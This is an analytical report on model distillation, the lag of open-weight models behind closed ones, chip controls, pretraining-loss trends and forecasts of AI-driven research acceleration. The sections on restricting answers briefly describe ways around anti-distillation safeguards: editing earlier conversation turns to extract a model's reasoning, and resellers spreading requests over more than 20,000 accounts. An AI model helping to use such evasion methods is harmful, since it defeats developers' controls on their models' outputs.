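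The US government took up the complaint in April, when a White House memo accused organisations based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation and promised to share information with American developers. The day before the memo, a House committee had advanced a bill that would require the government to name the companies responsible and let it sanction them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not added any Chinese developer of open-weight models to its trade blacklist for distillation.

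China's embassy in Washington said it opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies", Newsday reported. In talks with American officials in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). This Reuters investigation drew on more than 300 Chinese documents, in which researchers openly describe using distillation. In one case, a Shanghai university selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model.

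An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, crediting engineering, algorithms, data and model design as much as distillation. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one company. Most of the evidence comes from American companies, which compete with the companies they accuse of distillation.

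### How far the followers trail

If copying works, followers should match the leaders quickly. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in days. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

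| Measure | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China), overall index, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (US), overall index, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Best open-weight models, Epoch AI's capabilities index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Epoch AI's index of hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month average and Barry's hacking estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, both come from Epoch AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a similar lag of 4.4 months using a different measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka's figures show no clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

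Public tests probably understate the gap between the leading models and those behind them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones. A developer can train on problems that resemble a public test, deliberately or not, and distilled examples tend to cover familiar kinds of question. All these measures also leave out unreleased models that the leading companies use internally.

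Even a gap of eight to ten months is small for companies with perhaps a tenth of the leaders' compute. Amazon is one of the richest companies in the world, yet its open-weight model trails Moonshot's by about three months. To get near the frontier, a rich company also needs the researchers and has to choose to spend its money on that goal.

Prices are falling too. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. At that rate, it falls by more than half in four months, so a developer that catches up with the best model from a few months earlier also has to match a much lower price. Chinese and open-weight developers have managed this so far. According to Mozilla's comparison, an open-weight model came within two points of Claude Fable 5 on one index in August, at 30% of the price.

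### Why a leader needs different data

Followers can stay close to the leaders but not overtake them, because they train on solutions from stronger models, which the leaders don't have. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts. To get one correct solution from it, the developer has to generate and check about 1,000 attempts. A stronger model that succeeds half the time needs about two. Even if each of its attempts takes ten times as much compute, generating a correct solution takes one-fiftieth as much compute overall.

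A weaker model can even learn from a teacher model's worked solutions how to solve problems that it fails on every attempt of its own. This probably explains why distillation widened the range of solvable problems in Yue and colleagues' tests.

The leader has no stronger model to learn from. It has to find problems that its model can only just solve, pay experts to write them, or build a better pretrained model that succeeds more often. It also has to discover which training methods work, whereas a follower learns from a competitor's release that something is possible, and often roughly how. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore spend a smaller share of their compute on experiments. MiniMax's figures fit this idea, but they would look much like OpenAI's if MiniMax's video models were excluded. Z.ai's figures do not fit it.

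The benefit of copying also shrinks as the follower improves. Once the follower's model solves a problem as often as its teacher, the teacher's solutions are no more useful than its own. The follower then needs the same checkable tasks, expert time and compute as the leader, and may have had less practice at obtaining them. The Shanghai researchers who copied o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

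Leading organisations also use distillation to turn their largest models into smaller ones that are cheap to run. They can do this before they start selling the larger model, or without ever selling it.

### Restricting chips or restricting answers

American policy now targets both of the followers' resources. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from training models on American chips in other countries' data centres. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that exporters also need new licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. AI developers have also made their models' answers harder to collect. One of Anthropic's measures from October stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation. Zhou describes such editing as a way to extract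 the model's reasoning.

Chip restrictions hinder developers more when models generate their own training data, because a shortage of compute then also limits the supply of data. In reinforcement learning, a developer with a tenth of the chips can make only about a tenth as many attempts. Distillation reduces the effect of the restrictions, since a few billion tokens from a stronger model can replace a very large number of attempts. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because one expensive query could be used many times.

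Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because collecting and using another model's answers on a large scale also requires advanced chips. The compute requirements support this only in part. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's solutions takes very little compute, but pretraining a strong model first and continuing with reinforcement learning afterwards takes a great deal.

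Early signs suggest that the two kinds of restriction work together. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on anonymous sources, says that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its computing power abroad.

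If Moonshot's models continued to come out about two months behind the frontier, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, releasing them every year instead of every six months would raise their average lag from about five months to eight. The lag would grow from two months to eight between releases six months apart, and from two to fourteen between releases a year apart. This estimate is rough, because a company with less compute might also be further behind on the day of release, and another open-weight developer might release a comparable model in the meantime.

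A company that sells its model's answers has difficulty keeping them from distillers. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's complaint average fewer than 700 per account, which may be no more than a busy programmer makes. One network of resellers ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping its best model private or offering it only to selected customers, but it gives up revenue that would help pay for the next model.

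Open-weight models limit what any such measure can achieve. Anyone with the weights can privately generate unlimited answers, including the full reasoning, without an account that could be closed. A developer shut out of Claude could still train on the outputs of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is as capable as the best closed model was three months earlier. Blocking access to closed models therefore mainly slows the companies closest to the frontier. It slows other companies only later, when the models those companies release for them to copy are weaker than they would otherwise have been.

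## 2025–2026: forecasts of AI progress under data and compute limits

The pace of AI progress depends on how fast the leading developers improve their models, because other developers copy them. Forecasters disagree about whether a shortage of data or chips will slow the leaders. Part of the disagreement is about what caused recent progress, since forecasters who extend the trend have to assume that its causes will continue.

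### Better data or better models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effects of model recipes and training data by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe (a model's design, optimiser and training settings), from OpenAI's GPT-2 to the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, and one public text collection, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained combinations of recipes and collections on budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, looking for the best model size each time. Losses on different texts are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

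Gains from better data and better recipes are expressed as compute multipliers. If a new collection of training data lets a model reach the old score with a tenth of the compute, its multiplier is 10. Between 2019 and 2025, better data gave a multiplier of 12.0 and better recipes gave one of 3.7, equivalent to about 1.51 and 1.24 per year, compounded.

Patel and Han found that the two kinds of gain were mostly independent, since adding a recipe's effect to a collection's effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. Independent multipliers of 12.0 and 3.7 should combine to about 44, but changing both together gave a multiplier of only 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. Either the gains overlap or the noisy test scores inflated at least one of the estimates.

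The experiment also tested the quality of text, not its quantity. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP should have about 290 million parameters and train on 5.8 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText, the smallest collection, has about 9 billion. The largest current pretraining runs use about 50 million times as much compute. At that scale, careful selection may matter less, because a large model can learn from poor text that would waste a small model's capacity. Mohri and colleagues found the same reversal in their filtering experiments.

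Small experiments probably understate the value of model research too. Much of that research has gone into making large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable across many thousands of chips, and a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP doesn't have such problems. The results also depend on the choice of test. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because the tests use ordinary English prose.

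Most of the collections are selections from the same Common Crawl archive, so the data gains came largely from choosing better pages, which cannot go on forever. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data. They write that if it does little to extend the supply, the main source of pretraining progress will stall, though they have no particular reason to expect this. However, they also cite Ryan Greenblatt's point that AI researchers could automate much of the data selection, since it consists of training a model on a selection of text and checking the score.

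### OpenAI's loss record

Outsiders had little evidence about pretraining at the largest scale until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that most of the ability of modern AI comes from training a good predictor of text, so developers should track how good their predictors are. The record covers 13 base models, which have been pretrained but not yet fine-tuned or trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

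The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. It then changed little until late 2025 and fell steeply in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. GPT-4.5, a larger model released between the two, was the exception.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, which evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's work. Ordinary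 scaling laws predict a slowdown instead, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the one before.

How big the improvement is depends on E, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, and nobody knows E for this code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki lists this unknown floor among the measure's weaknesses. A rough calculation shows how much it matters. With the corrected Chinchilla constants and a compute-optimal split, the loss above E falls as compute to the power

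a·b/(a + b) = 0.348 × 0.366 / 0.714 ≈ 0.178.

The table starts from a loss of 0.91 and gives the yearly growth in compute that would produce each rate of decline if the training recipe never changed.

| Assumed value of E | Loss falls 0.022 a year | Loss falls 0.156 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 15-fold |

The exponent comes from web text and may be wrong for code. But in both rows, growth before 2026 is very slow for a company whose compute budget recently tripled in a year. OpenAI must have used most of its additional compute for other purposes, such as serving customers, running experiments, and reinforcement learning on fairly small base models.

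### Why the loss began to fall faster

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, gives the least dramatic explanation. On this account OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It solved the problem around March 2026 with a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had more chips by then than its pretraining had been using, so it could scale up several times in quick succession.

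If so, the steep line includes a good deal of catching up. Over the whole period since GPT-3.5, METR's two lines average a fall of roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate and a third of the later one. That average would be a safer basis for a forecast than the 2026 slope alone.

Better algorithms or better data could also have bent the curve, and they would keep lowering the loss as long as OpenAI kept finding improvements. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the x-axis, but OpenAI has not published those figures. A model that beat its predecessor with the same compute would be evidence of better algorithms or data, while one that needed ten times as much might not be.

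Of these explanations, help from AI would have the largest consequences, because better models would speed up the search for still better ones. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects something like this in the future. He thinks AI could contribute to a burst of discoveries about training methods as early as 2027. The loss record cannot show whether AI has already begun to help.

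Measurement error may also explain some of the bend. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has raised the possibility that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but adds that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out text and may not have corrected for the new tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) introduced with GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer covers the same code with 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, so an equally good model has an 11% higher loss per token, and GPT-4's 0.91 would become 1.01. An uncorrected change could therefore have hidden progress during the flat stretch after GPT-4. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

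### Anthropic's record and its reply

Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR compared the two curves and said Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but less clearly than OpenAI's. One reason is that Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies measured loss on different text, so their curves are not directly comparable.

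Anthropic never stalled and has a smaller bend than OpenAI, which suggests that delayed scaling explains part of OpenAI's bend. Delayed scaling doesn't explain Anthropic's own speed-up, if that proves real.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss misses the effect of reinforcement learning, which at Anthropic greatly improved ability while barely changing loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, as Lorica notes, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. A forecast based on loss alone would have missed most of the progress of 2024 and 2025.

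In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss fell much faster, but Techkoll reports no matching break in trend in either of two indexes of overall ability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR. Three METR researchers tentatively suggested that this is because models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for instance to reason at greater length. Improvements in that skill can raise test scores while barely changing the loss. If OpenAI's progress came mostly from longer reasoning before 2026 and more from pretraining afterwards, overall ability could have risen at a steady rate.

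Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the first half of this account. Progress sped up on three of its four measures at about the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a test that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on those conditions.

### Had pretraining run out of data?

OpenAI's record through 2026 makes it very unlikely that a shortage of text put a hard limit on pretraining. Its flat losses from 2023 to 2025 look like what a shortage would produce, and many people concluded at the time that pretraining had hit a wall. But GPT-4.5 was already an improvement in early 2025, and the loss fell well below GPT-4's in 2026, although no new source of text comparable to the internet had been found. The supply of public human text did not stop OpenAI, whether it used larger models,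 better methods, generated text or private data.

Scarcity may still make progress more expensive. OpenAI measured its loss on code, where it can check generated data by running programs and where it has many paying users. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one source of future gains. A larger share would lower the loss on OpenAI's codebase without making a model better at law or medicine, so OpenAI's measurements provide little evidence about subjects where good text is rarer.

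More text alone doesn't guarantee a lead, either. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected its training methods were less advanced.

### Davidson's case that data limits slow AI but don't stop it

The most ambitious forecasts are about what happens once AI can do AI research itself. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems do research faster, and progress keeps speeding up even if the number of chips stays the same. In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson examines whether data shortages could prevent this.

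Davidson starts from the point where a company's AI systems alone would make as much research progress as its human researchers alone. Reaching that point may be slow, because AI systems have plenty of code to learn from but much less material that demonstrates research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running. If skills learned in reinforcement learning don't transfer well between tasks, developers may have to record or simulate most of an AI researcher's work. Davidson accepts that this could cause a significant delay.

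Davidson thinks the quantity of data matters little beyond that point. Software progress means reaching the same ability with less compute and less data, so it does not depend on ever larger datasets. Research requires many experiments, but they can all use the same text.

Quality is a more serious problem. Developers now bring their data closer to the level of the best human work by filtering human text and paying experts. An AI system that has passed that level cannot get better examples from people, so it has to create them by thinking for a long time about each one or by inventing tasks harder than any that people have built. Davidson thinks this is possible because difficult tasks are often easier to set and check than to solve, but expects it to take more compute.

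AI's own discoveries create a further obstacle, which Davidson calls the paradigm tax. Today's models handle current AI methods well because they were trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. When an AI system invents a replacement for those methods, no such material exists yet. One paper would not be enough, since models need many varied examples to learn a concept properly. The system would have to write a large body of training material about its invention, or avoid promising ideas that it could not easily teach to its successor.

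Davidson argues that neither problem would stop the acceleration, because each problem makes every advance harder by about the same proportion. For example, if three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 8 and 5.3 months, and data problems make each take 50% longer, they would take 18, 12 and 8 months. Progress would be slower, but each advance would still take less time than the one before. Davidson would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the whole explosion.

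The argument depends heavily on that constant proportion. In the example, each interval is two thirds of the one before. If the handicap grew by half with every advance, the intervals would stop shrinking, and if it grew faster, they would lengthen. Song and colleagues found that a model's mistakes become harder to detect as the model gets stronger, although stronger models are also better at detecting them. Nobody has measured which effect is larger above human level, so a constant handicap is only a reasonable guess.

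### Would a better way of learning transfer?

An AI that does AI research well would still be far from able to do every other job, and critics expect data to matter most in closing that gap. Tom Reed and Dwarkesh Patel think AI will need large amounts of data from real workplaces. A commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter doubts the whole scenario for a related reason, arguing that by the time AI can automate AI research, developers will probably have spent tens of billions of dollars on training environments for every kind of knowledge work. If AI depends on so much human preparation, it may not be able to advance rapidly without more of it.

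Davidson agrees that today's methods would need millions of examples of every job. But the AI researchers in this scenario would first invent a method that learns from as few examples as a person does. If a thousand people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would produce over 300 years of experience. Many companies would refuse to share these records with an AI developer that also serves their competitors. Davidson expects developers to persuade them by paying high prices for the data, or by offering models that only the company supplying the data may use. Davidson guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year.

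All of this assumes that a learning method developed inside a data centre would work outside one. Davidson distinguishes a trained model from the method that trained it. A network trained to play chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned both games with the same method. The transformer, the design behind most language models, was made for text but also works for images, sound and robots. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, but people also use it to study string theory.

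These examples are good evidence that learning methods transfer, but weaker evidence that a method can both transfer and learn from little data. According to the news site Transformer, AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours, but systems of this kind can play an enormous number of practice games. Chess and Go have exact rules and a clear result, whereas a law firm cannot replay a case a million times. Transformers applied to images still need a great many images. That leaves humans as the only example of a learner that does both. Davidson says it is unclear how much language models' data efficiency has improved.

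Models already learn far more efficiently from a few examples in a prompt than they do in training, and Davidson expects this ability to improve greatly. AI systems could also turn a few real examples into many synthetic ones.

Davidson proposes a test that developers could run before any explosion. They would develop a learning method on mathematics and code, then try it on general computer use, the game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and old government IT systems. Success across these different tasks would make the premise much more credible. All of them can still be attempted repeatedly at little expense, so extending the method to nursing or negotiation would be a further step.

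### Research needs experiments, and experiments need chips

A shortage of chips for testing ideas, as well as a shortage of data, could hold back a company full of AI researchers. OpenAI's accounts for 2024 suggest that experiments need many chips, since final training runs took less than a tenth of its spending on research compute. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, described experiments as essential before a company commits to a long and costly run.

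Economists describe such a situation with a formula in which two inputs can partly replace each other:

Y = (½H^s + ½W^s)^(1/s).

Y is the pace of research, H is the compute available for experiments, and W is the amount of research labour, human or artificial. All three equal 1 today. The number s measures how easily labour can substitute for compute. In the table, H stays at 1 and only W increases.

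| Value of s | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

Whether AI labour could start an explosion on a fixed number of chips therefore depends largely on s. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated s in two ways, using records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they counted all research compute alike, labour could replace compute fairly easily. When they allowed for the growing amount of compute needed to experiment on models of the latest size, labour and compute were complements, as in the upper rows. Data from four companies over about ten years are too limited to choose between the two estimates.

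Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the same chips could run more experiments as software improves, because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. The argument holds only if the useful experiments can be small.

Some improvements help mainly in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If past progress relied on such methods, future progress would slow once the number of chips stopped growing. Davidson's September 2026 essay considers a case in which fixing training compute halves the rate of progress. That would halve r, the number of times software efficiency doubles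 when research effort doubles. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, so a fall from 1.2 to 0.6 would prevent a software intelligence explosion.

By late November Davidson thought the effect was probably small, because of how companies measure their progress. Comparing 2019's methods with 2025's on a very large run credits the newer methods with gains that only the growth in compute made possible. But companies probably compare methods every few months, when the size of their runs has hardly changed, so their estimates contain little of this error. Davidson is guessing about private measurements and asks companies to publish them.

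### Evidence from inside Anthropic

METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026 provides a partial test. According to *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), progress at Anthropic had become roughly twice as fast, while its training compute grew no faster than before. METR attributed the speed-up mostly to help from AI. Under the formula above, the pace can double only if s is −1 or higher, so this is evidence against the view that extra labour hardly helps. It doesn't rule out a limit at several times today's pace, which Davidson finds more plausible. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but was not confident about this, and Anthropic removed METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks from the public version.

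In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger who had written about Chinchilla's implications in 2022 offered a different explanation, that Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI assistants for that. Anthropic's models didn't begin to improve faster until late 2025, and the increase was about the same size.

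If nostalgebraist is right, the doubling came from a new training method and is weak evidence about whether AI labour can replace compute. Davidson replies in effect that the faster progress is still informative. If AI did not supply the extra research effort, the same effort must have been producing more than expected, unless hiring or experiment compute had also sped up. But a single new method can raise output for a year or two and then yield no further gains, as may have happened at OpenAI, so it is weak support for a forecast of continuing acceleration.

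### What the forecasts assume

Forecasting models tend to treat compute explicitly and data only indirectly. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* holds compute for experiments constant, has AI labour grow in proportion to software quality, and attributes half of recent progress to software, meaning everything except compute, including data. Data in the model therefore keeps improving in step with algorithms. That assumption is risky because most of the efficiency gain in Patel and Han's small experiments came from better selection from a limited stock of human text.

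The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects the fastest progress. In its timelines update of November 2026, every author thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. They put the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their model assumes that compute for experiments is a bottleneck, as a commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter points out. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so nostalgebraist's objection matters a great deal to their dates. Davidson is less confident and thinks an explosion may or may not happen.

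Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), also expect abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a widening gap between tasks whose answers a machine can check and open-ended work. The supply of environments is weakest for open-ended work, and a faster AI researcher would not automatically close the gap.

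Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan disagree most sharply with Davidson about what happens afterwards. Davidson allows about a year for AI to learn most jobs in competitive industries, arguing that a company that refuses to adopt it will lose to one that does. The other three expect people and organisations to set the pace, whatever the models can do. Those organisations also own the records of work. If a hospital takes five years to decide who may record its doctors, a method that needs only four months of recordings still can't be used there until the hospital decides.
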